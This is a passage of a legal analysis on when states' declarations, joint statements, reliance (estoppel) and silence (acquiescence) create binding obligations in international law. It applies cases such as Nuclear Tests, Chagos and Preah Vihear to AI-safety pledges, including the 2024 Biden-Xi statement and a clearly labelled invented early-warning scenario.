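An older rule might have helped France. International courts disregard offers and admissions that States make in negotiations if the negotiations do not end in a complete agreement. The Court thought this rule did not apply, because France had spoken publicly and on its own initiative rather than making Australia an offer. The rule would still protect a government that offers a concession while negotiating an AI declaration and later withdraws it.

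Australia's scepticism did not count against the finding. The Court said that it had to form its own view of what the author of a declaration meant, and that it was not bound by the opinion of a State with no part in the text. The same reasoning should also prevent a government from creating an obligation for another State by insisting that the other State made a promise.

The Court also said that statements by which States limit their own freedom of action should be interpreted restrictively. If judges read such statements broadly, ministers would have to clear their remarks with lawyers. A 2006 report to the International Law Commission recorded this concern, noting that States should be able to speak without fear of taking on legal commitments.

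In the French case, the rule mainly limited what France had promised. France had to stop atmospheric tests, but it could continue testing underground, and it had not conceded that the earlier tests were illegal. The judgment allowed a return to the Court if the judgment's basis was ever affected. New Zealand, whose parallel case had ended in the same way, tried this in 1995 when France announced a new series of underground tests. The Court rejected the request because the 1974 judgment had covered only atmospheric tests.

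### Did France mean to be bound?

Several signs suggested that France did not intend to bind itself. It denied that the Court could hear the case, maintained throughout that its tests broke no rule of international law, and in January 1974 withdrew from the 1928 treaty that Australia was using to bring the claim. Its officials also said it was ending atmospheric tests because it had become able to test underground, which was not obviously a promise never to resume them.

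Bruno Simma, a German member of the ILC who later became a judge of the ICJ, made a related criticism. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2629th meeting* (2000) records him as saying that the Court had been handed a political "hot potato" and had dealt with it by reaching "rash conclusions" about unilateral promises. He thought it might have been much more cautious in other circumstances. A ruling on the tests themselves would have set the Court against a nuclear power that refused to appear before it, and the Court avoided having to make one by finding that there was a promise.

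The Court's procedure is also open to criticism. Four of the six statements came after the hearings closed in July, and the Court did not reopen the hearings to let either side comment. It reasoned that Australia had already discussed the June communiqué and had since commented publicly on later statements. But the comments it cited date from 26 September, before the October press conference that the Court relied on to find that France had dropped the phrase "in the normal course of events".

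In the Court's defence, it judged intention by outward evidence, as it does with treaties. Two States were suing France to end its atmospheric nuclear tests when the French President announced publicly that the current round would be the last. The Court thought France had to assume that other governments might take note of this and rely on it. On that view, the President's private intention doesn't matter, just as it didn't matter what Bahrain's foreign minister thought he was signing in Doha.

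The rule that a State's declaration can bind it if the State intends to be bound is now secure, since the ICJ and the ILC have both repeated it. But the majority in *Nuclear Tests* (1974) seems to have found that intention too readily in France's statements. Later cases have mostly found no binding commitment, so a government relying on *Nuclear Tests* against another State should expect a court to require clearer evidence of intention.

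### The Guiding Principles as a working test

In August 2006, after nine reports from its Special Rapporteur, the International Law Commission adopted ten Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations that can create legal obligations. The principles organise the cases into a usable test, but cover only formal declarations made with the intent to create obligations. The Commission recognised that a State's informal conduct, or even its silence, might also bind it, and that it is often hard in practice to tell whether the legal effect comes from the State's intention or from the expectations it raised in others.

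The declaration should normally be public, because publicity suggests that the State means to commit itself. Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal and Jordan's 1988 renunciation of its claims to the West Bank were both public. A statement that concerns only two States can be made privately between them, as Ihlen's was. The declaration can be spoken or written.

The State must have **intended to be bound**, and most claims fail on this condition. The ILC tests for this intention by looking at the content of the declaration, all the circumstances and the reactions of other States. For instance, in April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, gave assurances about nuclear weapons to States that had none. Those States questioned whether the assurances were binding, and the ILC thought the wording supported their doubts.

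In the *Frontier Dispute* between Burkina Faso and Mali, decided in 1986, Burkina Faso relied on a press interview in which Mali's president had said that Mali would comply with a regional mediation commission's decision, even if it put the frontier through Mali's own capital. The ICJ chamber found no intention to be bound. The two States could easily have made the commission's findings binding through an ordinary agreement, with each side accepting them on the same terms. Because they had not, the chamber saw no reason to read the interview as a promise by Mali alone.

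This was the chamber's main reason for distinguishing the French case. France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful, so a public announcement was the natural way to commit itself. Mali could have negotiated without that difficulty. The president's extravagant language may also have counted against treating his statement as binding, since few people would take literally an offer to run the border through the capital.

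The ICJ reached a similar result in *Nicaragua v. United States*, also in 1986. The United States argued that Nicaragua had bound itself to hold free elections, because its revolutionary leaders had included them in a plan they sent to the Organization of American States in 1979. The Court treated this as a political promise. It found nothing in the documents from which it could infer that anyone had intended a legal undertaking, even though free elections were an important subject and the leaders had made the promise in writing to an international organisation.

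A declaration can bind a State only if the person making it has the authority to do so. Heads of State, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority because of the office they hold. Other ministers, and some officials, may bind the State within their own fields if it has authorised them. A technology minister might therefore be able to promise access to test results for AI models, but probably not to make promises about nuclear forces. The director of a national AI safety institute would have a weaker claim to authority than the minister, and another government would be wise to ask who had approved the promise.

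Domestic limits on an official's power do not necessarily determine whether a declaration binds the State. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later found void under Colombian law because he had lacked authority to make the commitment. But the International Law Commission reports that the Colombian authorities have not challenged its validity internationally.

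A State can address its declaration to one State, several States, the whole international community or some other entity. Jordan addressed its statement on the West Bank to the Palestine Liberation Organization as well as to Israel and the rest of the world. A declaration cannot create duties for other States unless they clearly accept them. A government could promise to keep its own AI systems out of nuclear command, but it could not impose the same rule on other States by announcing it.

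A State's declaration binds it only if the terms are clear and specific. In *Armed Activities* (2006), the Democratic Republic of the Congo tried to sue Rwanda before the ICJ, but Rwanda's reservation to the Genocide Convention was an obstacle. The Congo pointed out that Rwanda's justice minister had told a UN human rights body that her country would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. The Court accepted that a minister in her position might be able to bind the State, but found the statement too vague because she had named no particular reservation and given no date.

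The Rwandan minister's wording will sound familiar to anyone who follows AI policy. A government that says it will "soon" bring its rules on advanced AI into line with international standards has not identified the rules, the standards or a deadline. If the terms are clear enough to create some obligation but its extent is in doubt, the ILC's principles require the narrower reading. They also give the text priority over the surrounding circumstances. (A promise to violate one of international law's most basic prohibitions, such as the ban on genocide, would be void however clearly the State expressed it.)

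### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and took a common position on AI and nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account instead of a joint text, and the two accounts use slightly different verbs.

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same phrase, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. A few hours later the ministry published its spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed" and lists the point among the meeting's "common understandings".

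The statements easily pass the tests of publicity and authority, because both governments published them and both speakers were heads of State. None of the accounts quotes either president on the point, but the ICJ counted a communiqué from the French President's office, so an official summary should be enough. The White House could not have bound China by describing what Xi said, but China published its own accounts. It also makes no difference whether the two presidents were addressing each other or the world.

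It is harder to say whether the terms are clear and specific. A system that launched nuclear weapons without any human decision would plainly contradict them, but they leave a lot open beyond that. For example, an AI system might filter the warning data, recommend a strike and give a president three minutes to approve it. Governments could disagree about whether that counts as human control. Biden and Xi also agreed on the principle that human control is needed, without saying what they would do, whereas the French President announced what would happen to his country's tests.

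The evidence of intention is weaker still. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records what Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters on the day of the meeting: "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He saw no imminent risk that either country would hand control of its weapons to AI. He hoped that others could carry the work forward, but would not predict further steps.

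Sullivan repeatedly called the result an "agreement" and told reporters that the readout would describe it as one, but the published readout uses "affirmed" instead. In ordinary speech, two people who share an opinion are in agreement, so the word is weak evidence of legal intention. If the United States had wanted a legal undertaking, its officials had every opportunity to say so.

At the same meeting, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Biden that it was important to match words with actions and that China had always honoured its words. This claim to be reliable does not turn everything China says into a legal promise. Xi was speaking about relations between the two countries generally, and went on to warn the United States against saying one thing and doing another. Still, a lawyer looking for a commitment by China might quote him, and the quotation would be awkward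 for China if it ever abandoned the principle.

The circumstances also differ from those of the French case. France faced two lawsuits from States that wanted the tests to end, and its announcements met their demand. Neither the United States nor China was being sued over automated launch systems. The *Frontier Dispute* is the closer precedent, since two presidents meeting in person could have made an ordinary agreement if they wanted to be bound. A reporter noted that China had earlier refused to sign a text on the same subject in Seoul and asked Sullivan whether its position had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak to China's decision-making. Beijing may have changed its policy, or it may have found a line in a readout less constraining than a signed text.

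The November statements therefore probably created no legal obligation for either State. It would be similarly difficult to treat them as a binding agreement between the two, because the accounts show a shared view but very little sign that both intended to be bound. The statements still had political value. Sullivan said that the two countries had never made this statement before, and openly rejecting it would do either of them some political harm.

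### Whether a later government could withdraw

A declaration that binds a State also binds its later governments, just as a treaty does. If the United States had bound itself in Lima, the obligation would therefore have survived the end of the Biden administration two months later.

A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would implement the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not", he answered, adding that the incoming administration would make its own decisions. This suggests that he regarded the statement as policy, but it is not strong evidence, because an outgoing official cannot guarantee that his successors will obey a treaty either.

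A State can sometimes withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. The ICJ said in *Nuclear Tests* that it could not read the French undertaking as leaving France an arbitrary power to reconsider. The International Law Commission built on this in its tenth principle, which gives a non-exhaustive list of considerations for judging whether a withdrawal is arbitrary: whether the declaration has terms about revocation, how far the States owed the obligation have relied on it, and how far there has been a fundamental change of circumstances.

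Neither government's account of the November statement mentions withdrawal. If the statement did bind the United States, that omission would not leave a later president free to withdraw it at will, since the French statements had no withdrawal terms either.

China's reliance would count against him if China could show it. It might, for example, have cancelled an automated launch system because of what Biden said. States keep such decisions secret, so the proof would be difficult. (The same reliance might also support a separate claim of estoppel.)

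A fundamental change of circumstances would be hard to establish. The ILC adopted the strict test used for treaties, under which the change must be unforeseen, affect an essential basis of the State's consent and radically transform its remaining obligations. A new president with a different view of AI would fall far short of that test. The argument would be stronger if China had put an AI system in charge of its launch decisions, because the American commitment would then have lost much of its basis.

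Since the statement probably does not bind the United States, a later president could most likely drop it without meeting any of these conditions. That president would still have to respect other rules of international law on the use of nuclear weapons, which do not depend on what Biden and Xi said.

A government that wants its promise to bind later governments could declare that it "undertakes" not to let any AI system launch a nuclear weapon without a human order, and that it may withdraw the undertaking on twelve months' notice. Although it allows withdrawal, the notice clause would help to show that the government intended a legal obligation, because a mere policy can be dropped without notice.

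### A sentence inside a shared text

A court is unlikely to accept that this doctrine makes a summit declaration binding when it fails as a treaty. The argument would be that each Bletchley participant publicly "resolved" to support research on AI safety and is therefore bound by its own statement, even if the participants made no agreement.

The wording of a joint statement is usually a compromise that every government involved could accept, so it reveals little about whether any one of them intended to bind itself. One government may have wanted a firm promise and another none, and both may have accepted "resolve" because each could read it in its own way. A French president at a press conference, by contrast, chooses his own words, so they are good evidence of what France means.

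A further problem is that a State usually joins a common promise because the others are making it too. If it did not mean to be bound together with them, it is unlikely to have meant to be bound alone, whatever they did. The chamber in the *Frontier Dispute* was unwilling to find a unilateral promise where two States could have made a mutual one. Governments at a summit can make an agreement even more easily, and if they avoid one, they most likely did not want an obligation.

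Joint statements can fall within the doctrine. According to the International Law Commission's record of its 2000 debate, the French member, Alain Pellet, gave the example of several creditor States jointly declaring debt relief for another country. He argued that, for the debtor, this has the same effect as a unilateral promise. He admitted that it was not obvious how to distinguish such declarations from treaties among the States making them, and suggested leaving them out of the Commission's draft.

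Pellet's example depends on an outsider receiving the promise. In an AI equivalent, five governments might jointly declare that they will give free access to their testing laboratories to any country that lacks one. Such a country could argue that the five had bound themselves to it, even if it had not helped draft the declaration. Most lines in the Bletchley Declaration have no such beneficiary, because the participants mainly describe what they will do with one another.

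The case is also stronger if the shared text assigns an act to one named State. If an annex to a declaration said that Canada would open a testing centre by 30 June and fund it for five years, it would be clear who had made the promise and what it covered. Pledging conferences, where governments announce their individual contributions to a common cause, work in roughly this way. Pellet thought they raised the question of whether a State intends to be bound. Even a precise figure would not settle that question, because a government can state exactly how much it plans to give without accepting a legal duty to pay.

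A State's own statement about a shared text can matter more than the text. A prime minister might leave a summit and tell reporters, "Whatever the others decide, my country will not deploy an AI model until our institute has tested it, and we consider ourselves legally bound by that." The declaration she has just endorsed may be vague and non-binding, but a court would examine her own statement separately. She has the authority to speak for her State, her promise is public and specific, and she has left very little doubt that she intends it to be binding.

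## When reliance on a pledge creates an estoppel

Under the doctrine of estoppel, a State can lose the right to go back on a pledge it never meant to be binding if another State has legitimately relied on that pledge.

A binding unilateral declaration takes effect when the State makes it, but an estoppel arises only once another State has acted on the statement. Under estoppel, a State can freely withdraw its statement until then, and afterwards only the State that acted is protected. If a government announced that it would publish all its tests of AI models, it might owe that duty to every other State if the announcement was a binding declaration, whereas an estoppel would protect only a State that had given something up because of the announcement.

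The speaker's intention still matters indirectly, because a State that knew a statement was purely political will struggle to justify relying on it. But judges ask what the listener was entitled to conclude, so a government can't avoid an estoppel by producing cabinet papers that show it privately meant something else.

### What Denmark and the Netherlands failed to prove

The usual starting point is *North Sea Continental Shelf*, which the ICJ decided in 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by the equidistance method, which places every point on the boundary equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. This favoured them because the German coast curves inwards. The method appeared in a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but never ratified. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had nonetheless accepted it through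 its conduct and public statements.

The Court was reluctant to let a State become bound by a treaty through its conduct and declarations when the treaty had its own procedure for joining. It said that only an estoppel could help Denmark and the Netherlands. For that, West Germany's past conduct and declarations had to show acceptance clearly and consistently, and Denmark or the Netherlands had to have relied on them and, as a result, changed position to its detriment or suffered some prejudice. The Court found no evidence of this.

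Later cases clarified the test. In 1990 the ICJ described the reliance as either to the detriment of the State that relied or to the advantage of the State that made the statement. In the 1984 *Gulf of Maine* case, Canada cited a letter from an official in the US Bureau of Land Management as evidence of the American position on a maritime boundary. An ICJ chamber held that Canada could not treat a mid-level official's letter on a technical matter as a US government declaration about the country's international boundaries.

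States have often pleaded estoppel since the ICJ applied it in a 1962 dispute over a temple on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, but the argument has rarely succeeded, according to *The Chagos Arbitration*, a JD Supra commentary for practising lawyers.

### The promises made at Lancaster House

The main modern case in which a claim of estoppel succeeded is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration* (2015), in which five arbitrators ruled on a dispute between Mauritius and the United Kingdom.

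In 1965 Mauritius was a British colony negotiating its independence. The United Kingdom wanted to separate the Chagos Archipelago from it and keep the islands so that the United States could build a military base there. Mauritian ministers had asked for a lease instead, and for better access to the American sugar market. On 23 September, at Lancaster House in London, they agreed in principle to the separation in return for several undertakings. The United Kingdom would pay up to £3 million in compensation and return the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. Mauritius would have the benefit of any oil or minerals found there. The United Kingdom would also use its good offices with the United States to keep fishing rights available to Mauritius as far as practicable.

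Mauritius became independent in 1968. British governments kept repeating the undertakings for decades, and Margaret Thatcher told the House of Commons in 1980 that the islands would revert to Mauritius if they were no longer needed for defence. When the United Kingdom introduced fishing licences around the islands, it gave some to Mauritian vessels free of charge. On 1 April 2010, it declared a marine protected area around the archipelago, and it later ended commercial fishing there. Mauritius began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

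The United Kingdom argued that the undertakings were political because they were loosely worded and a colony could not make a treaty with the State that governed it. The tribunal held that independence had turned the 1965 bargain into an agreement between two States. It also held that, whatever doubt remained about that, the United Kingdom had repeated its undertakings so often since 1968 that it was estopped from denying that they bound it.

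### Why the tribunal found an estoppel

The tribunal set out four elements of estoppel. First, one State must have made clear and consistent representations, by words, conduct or silence. Second, the person who made them must have had authority to speak for that State on the subject. Third, the representations must have led another State to act to its detriment, suffer a prejudice or confer a benefit on the first State. Fourth, the reliance must have been legitimate.

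The tribunal readily found both representation and authority. British ministers and diplomats had repeated the undertakings for about forty years, and prime ministers and foreign secretaries clearly had authority over the subject.

Reliance was harder to see, because Mauritius had not built or closed anything, but the tribunal found it in what Mauritius had given up. In 1965 its ministers had accepted the separation of the islands instead of holding out for the better terms they had first sought. After independence Mauritius continued to rely on the undertakings in its dealings with the United Kingdom, which benefited for years from fairly quiet relations over the islands. This is a generous view of reliance, because it depends on what Mauritius would have done without the undertakings. A stricter court might want documents to prove that a State would have pressed harder.

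The tribunal had to decide whether Mauritius could legitimately rely on statements that might not have been legally binding when British ministers made them. It held that estoppel applies to commitments whose original legal intent is ambiguous or obscure, but which deserve legal recognition because of the reliance placed on them. If a State has plainly bound itself, the other State can enforce the commitment directly and does not need estoppel.

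The tribunal did not require Mauritius to prove that the United Kingdom originally meant to be bound. If it had, estoppel would have added nothing to the law of agreements and unilateral declarations. But the tribunal's reasoning covers ambiguous statements, and applying it to a statement whose author had clearly ruled out any legal effect would stretch it considerably.

### How far the award reaches

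A tribunal set up under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea found that a colonial-era undertaking obliged the United Kingdom to hand back the Chagos Archipelago one day. *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration*, a journal article that shares the award's name, argues that few people would have predicted such a result when States adopted the convention. Its main complaint is that the award opens the way for similar tribunals to take jurisdiction over matters that have little to do with the sea.

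According to the US-Asia Law Institute's *Mauritius v United Kingdom*, the tribunal declined to decide which State was the "coastal state" because that was essentially a dispute about sovereignty. It could consider the undertakings only as they bore on duties in the convention, such as the duty to have due regard to another State's rights. No comparable treaty gives a tribunal power over AI safety pledges, so a State that relied on a pledge could have a good case of estoppel but no tribunal to hear it.

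A 2019 advisory opinion from the ICJ to the UN General Assembly weakened the tribunal's first answer. The Court said that the separation of the islands had not reflected the free and genuine will of the people of Mauritius, and that there could be no international agreement when one side was under the other's authority. The tribunal had relied on what happened to the bargain after independence, so the two decisions don't flatly contradict each other. Still, estoppel now looks like the firmer basis for the undertakings, because it rests on what the United Kingdom said to an independent State.

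The Court has been less receptive to estoppel in its own cases. When Bolivia sued Chile over access to the sea, it pleaded estoppel as well as agreement. The Court accepted in 2018 that Chile had repeatedly said it was willing to negotiate, but held that these statements did not indicate an obligation to do so. It found that Bolivia had not shown a change in its position to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage. The Court also refused to recognise a general rule of international law protecting "legitimate expectations", the phrase the *Chagos* tribunal had used to explain the purpose of estoppel. A government that has relied on an AI pledge would therefore need to show what it did as a result, not just that it expected the pledge to be kept.

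### A political declaration in the South China Sea

Seven months after the *Chagos* award, another tribunal under the same convention considered diplomatic texts that look much more like today's AI declarations. The Philippines had begun an arbitration against China over maritime rights in the South China Sea. China refused to take part, but in December 2014 it published a position paper arguing that the two States had agreed to settle these disputes only by negotiation.

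China relied on a series of joint statements with the Philippines and on the 2002 Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea, which it had signed with the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In the declaration, the signatories "undertake" to resolve their disputes peacefully, through friendly consultations and negotiations. "Undertake" is a stronger verb than any in the Bletchley Declaration, and foreign ministers had signed the text.

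In its *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015), the tribunal held that the 2002 declaration was a political document and created no binding agreement on how to settle disputes. Much of the declaration's wording repeated duties the States already had, and during the negotiations in 2000 a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry had said the document would be political rather than legal. The signatories also kept trying to negotiate a further code of conduct, which suggests they did not think they had settled the matter in 2002. The tribunal took a similar view of the joint statements between China and the Philippines.

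The tribunal added that the result would have been the same if the declaration had been binding, because a promise to negotiate does not by itself prevent a state from going to a tribunal when negotiation fails. The estoppel argument fails for the same reason. The Philippines had repeatedly said that it wanted to negotiate, but it had not clearly and consistently said that it would never sue, which is what China needed to show. The ICJ reasoned the same way in 1998, when it rejected Nigeria's argument that Cameroon could not bring a case because the two states had long discussed their border in bilateral bodies.

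China would also have had trouble proving the other elements of estoppel. It would have struggled to name anything it gave up because the Philippines had promised to talk. Showing that its reliance was legitimate would have been harder still, since a government that has publicly described a text as political can't easily claim to have understood it as a legal assurance.

China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2015), issued the day after the award, rejected it as null and void. The award still legally binds both States, but a government that hopes to enforce a pledge through estoppel may find that the other side ignores the ruling.

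As its part of a bargain, the United Kingdom told one State what would happen to specific islands and repeated this for decades, whereas the 2002 declaration set out how eleven governments hoped to behave. Most sentences in the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations resemble the 2002 text, as do the Lima statements on AI and nuclear weapons.

### An invented case: the early warnings that stopped

No State is known to have claimed estoppel over an AI pledge. The following case is invented, including all the figures.

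In March 2027 the prime ministers of States A and B issue a joint statement that does not mention its legal status. In it, A says that its national testing institute will warn B within 48 hours of finding that an AI model can break into a power grid without human direction or help an amateur make a biological weapon. In November A's prime minister repeats this before B's parliament and adds that B "need not duplicate our work".

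B has its own monitoring programme, with 120 staff and a budget of $40 million a year. In January 2028 it tells A that it plans to close the programme because of the pledge, and A's foreign ministry welcomes the decision. B closes it on 1 July 2028. A sends nine warnings over the next nine months, then stops without notice on 31 March 2029. Rebuilding the programme will take B 18 months and cost $90 million on top of its normal budget.

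A's representation is clear and consistent. It specifies who will send the warning, what will trigger it and how quickly it will arrive. The prime minister made the representation twice, and the nine warnings show that both governments understood it the same way. A prime minister also has authority to speak for the State on any subject.

B can show detriment, though A will dispute the amount. B saved $30 million during the nine months it relied on A's warnings, so its net financial loss is $60 million. It will also have no early warning of its own for 18 months, which may be the more serious injury but is hard to price. Causation is easy to prove because B told A in advance why it was closing the programme.

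The case would probably depend on whether B's reliance was legitimate. A would argue that no prudent government relies on a joint statement for part of its security, and that B could have asked for a treaty. B would reply that A's prime minister had told B's parliament that B need not duplicate A's work, and that A had then welcomed the closure. B has the better argument, because A knew exactly what B was about to give up and encouraged it. If A regarded the pledge as mere policy, it should have said so in January 2028.

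B should therefore be able to establish an estoppel, though the ICJ might not agree, because it has seldom accepted one. If B succeeded, A could not deny that it owed B the warnings, and it would have been in breach since it first failed to send one.

How long A must keep sending warnings is less certain. The *Chagos* tribunal treated the British undertakings as binding without setting an end date, but those undertakings concerned territory, where States expect permanence. For a warning service, a court might let A withdraw once B had had time to rebuild its own. This would protect B from the harm of relying on A without making A run the service forever.

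The result depends heavily on the facts. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed fact | Element affected | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A says only that it "will seek to share relevant information where appropriate" | Clear representation | No estoppel, because A has not said what it will do |
| The head of A's testing institute makes the pledge by email, and no minister repeats or endorses it | Authority | No estoppel, unless the government had authorised the email |
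| B's cabinet had already decided in 2026 to close the programme to save money | Causation | No estoppel, because the pledge changed nothing |
| B keeps its programme open | Detriment | No estoppel, although A breaks the same promise |
| A tells B in December 2027 that it may stop the warnings at any time | Legitimacy | No estoppel, because B took a risk it knew about |
| B closes the programme secretly, and A never learns of it | Legitimacy | Doubtful; the speech still invited reliance, but A never had the chance to correct B |
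| A gives 18 months' notice before it stops | Detriment | Little or nothing to claim, because B can rebuild in time |
| State C, which the pledge never mentioned, reads it and closes its own programme | Representation and legitimacy | Probably no estoppel in favour of C |

Estoppel compensates for misplaced trust, so it does little for a cautious State. In the row where B keeps its programme open, a government that did so because it distrusted A has no claim when A breaks its word, while one that trusted A completely may have a strong claim.

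B might still have a claim if it kept the programme but gave A some advantage because of the pledge, such as letting A's institute use $25 million worth of computing time in B's national data centre. The *Chagos* test covers a benefit to the State that made the representation, so B would not need to show that it had closed anything. If A had promised the warnings in exchange for the computing time, however, B should argue first that the two governments had made an agreement.

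Whether B loses money overall depends on when A stops sending warnings. If A stopped after three years, B would have saved $120 million, which is $30 million more than the cost of rebuilding, and A could argue that the pledge had left B better off. B would then have to base its claim on the 18 months without warnings, and that claim would be much stronger if something went wrong in that time.

The scope of the pledge also matters. A promised to pass on what its testing institute found. If a developer refused to give the institute access to a new model, the institute would find nothing and A would have nothing to report. B could not use estoppel to turn a promise to share findings into a promise to obtain them. Nor could it use this doctrine against the developer. (Some national laws have a related rule called promissory estoppel, under which a company might have to answer for its own assurances.)

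### The disagreement in the International Law Commission

The invented joint statement contained no disclaimer. The law is less clear when governments make a pledge in a text that everyone accepts is non-binding, and one of them relies on it anyway. The ILC took up this question in 2026 without settling it.

Forteau's *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2024) calls the use of estoppel and acquiescence for such agreements "a recurrent debate among authors" and lists it among the points for the ILC to examine. Breaking a non-binding agreement breaches no legal duty, so an estoppel would have to create the obligation.

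Governments in the Americas had already expressed some doubt. In 2018 a rapporteur for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States (OAS), reported that no OAS member replying to a survey had accepted that a non-binding agreement could have legal effects, such as estoppel. Forteau thought this overstated the replies. Some, including those of the Dominican Republic and Peru, said only that such agreements have no *binding* effects. A government can hold that view and still accept that its words might count against it under another rule.

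The International Law Commission (ILC) debated the topic in plenary from 6 to 19 May 2026, according to its bulletin. Santalova reports that some members found the idea of legal implications from non-binding agreements paradoxical, while others answered that such agreements do not exist in a legal vacuum. Members were more cautious about whether a position stated in a non-binding agreement could create an estoppel than about using such agreements to interpret treaties. She does not name the cautious members or give their reasons, so her account does not establish a majority view against estoppel, let alone a vote.

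She does record one intervention relevant to the *Chagos* award, by Bimal Patel of India, who urged particular caution about agreements from the colonial and post-colonial periods because joining some of them had been the "price of independence". Estoppel favoured the former colony in *Chagos*, but the same rule could hold another former colony to something its leaders said when they had little real choice.

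The definition the ILC provisionally adopted in June leaves room for either answer, because it covers agreements that create no obligations "as such". Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, said that the ILC would return to the other possible consequences of these agreements at its next sessions. Supporters of estoppel can argue that the text *as such* binds nobody, and that any obligation comes from the separate rule that protects reliance. Forteau made a similar distinction in his 2024 report, where he wrote that for some legal effects the agreement counts as a fact rather than as an agreement. He gave estoppel as a case to study. On this approach, a court would use the joint statement as evidence of what one government told another, as it might use a letter or a speech.

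Opponents can reply that allowing estoppel undermines the bargain. When two governments choose a non-binding text, each gives up the power to hold the other to it, and a State that later pleads estoppel is trying to recover that power. Forteau himself, borrowing a phrase from the scholar F. Jiménez García, said that the project should not turn legal principles into "Trojan horses" that defeat the intentions of the governments that make these agreements.

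There is also the practical objection that States will make fewer pledges if a court might later hold them to what they said. The Argentine member, Oyarzábal (2026), came close to it in the May debate when he warned, in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports*, that pursuing legal clarity could deprive States of a type of instrument they increasingly use. He was speaking about legal effects in general, not estoppel, and he still thought the ILC should address the possible effects directly but briefly, and keep to established law.

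The objection has some force for AI, because governments often make safety pledges before they know what their agencies can deliver or how the technology will develop. If State A's lawyers had feared an estoppel, A might have replaced its 48-hour promise to B with "will seek to share relevant information where appropriate", or promised nothing.

But A can easily control this risk. An estoppel requires a clear representation, real reliance and good reason to rely, and B would lack good reason to rely if A told it, before it acted, that the warnings may stop. A disclaimer in the text would also help, though it may not protect A from everything it says and does later. The risk of estoppel would mostly deter governments that want others to depend on their promises while remaining free to drop them without notice. Losing some of those promises might not be bad, since B would have been safer with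 its own programme than with a warning service that could end suddenly.

There is little evidence either way. States have used non-binding agreements more and more in recent decades, as Santalova notes, and the *Chagos* award does not seem to have deterred them. But the award concerned unusual facts, and most officials who draft joint statements have probably never read it. An ILC conclusion endorsing estoppel would be much more prominent, and foreign ministries might well react to it. Forteau is due to propose draft conclusions on legal implications in his next report, and Santalova expects the fuller debate in 2027.

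## When silence counts as consent

A State that lost nothing by relying on a pledge will struggle to plead estoppel, but it may still argue acquiescence, meaning that another State accepted an obligation by staying silent. In *Gulf of Maine* (1984), a chamber of the International Court of Justice defined acquiescence as tacit recognition shown by a State's own conduct "which the other party may interpret as consent".

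A State that relies on acquiescence has to show that it made a claim, or acted in a way that implied one; that the other State knew about this, or must have known; that the circumstances called for a response; and that the other State then stayed silent for longer than was reasonable. The ICJ sums this up with a Latin maxim meaning roughly that someone who keeps silent seems to consent if he ought to have spoken and was able to.

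The ICJ and arbitral tribunals have applied consistent conditions before treating silence as consent, according to *The legal value of silence as state conduct*. Lawyers disagree about whether silence counts because the silent State meant to consent or because of its effect on other States. The chamber's definition leans towards the second view because it depends on what the other State may conclude. A government that kept quiet out of politeness therefore can't be sure that this explanation will help it later.

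### The map of Preah Vihear

In 1904 Siam (now Thailand) signed a boundary treaty with France, which conducted Cambodia's foreign relations. The frontier along the Dangrek mountains was to follow the watershed, the line that separates the river basins. A commission of French and Siamese officers had to fix its exact course. The commission's two presidents travelled along the range and visited Preah Vihear, an ancient temple on a promontory above the Cambodian plain, but left no record of any decision about the temple.

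Siam lacked the means to map the frontier, so it asked French officers to do the work. They finished eleven maps in late 1907, one of which put the whole promontory, including the temple, in Cambodia. The joint commission had stopped working months earlier and never approved this map, so the map was not binding at first.

The Siamese government received 50 of about 160 sets of maps. Its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French minister in Bangkok and asked for another fifteen copies of each map to send to provincial governors. Nobody on the Siamese side objected to the boundary line on the maps, then or for many years. In the *Case concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the International Court of Justice held that the circumstances called for Siam to react within a reasonable period if it disagreed, and that by failing to do so it had acquiesced.

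It had plenty of later opportunities to object.

| Date | Occasion | What Siam (later Thailand) did |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | A Franco-Siamese commission met in Bangkok to turn the maps into an atlas | Raised no objection to the line |
| 1930 | Prince Damrong visited the temple, where a French official received him under the French flag | Did nothing; the prince later sent the official photographs |
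| 1934–35 | Its own survey found that the map departed from the watershed | Went on using the French map |
| 1937 | A new treaty with France confirmed the existing frontiers, as one had in 1925 | Did not mention the temple, and its survey department produced a map showing it in Cambodia |
| 1947 | A conciliation commission in Washington heard its complaints about the frontier | Complained about other stretches, and filed a map showing the temple in Cambodia |
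| 1949–50 | France sent four notes about Thai keepers at the temple | Answered none of them |
| 1954 | Cambodia, by then independent, sent three notes | Acknowledged the first without explanation and ignored the others |

Thailand first questioned the map in talks with Cambodia in 1958. Cambodia sued the following year, and in June 1962 the Court held by nine votes to three that the temple was in Cambodian territory.

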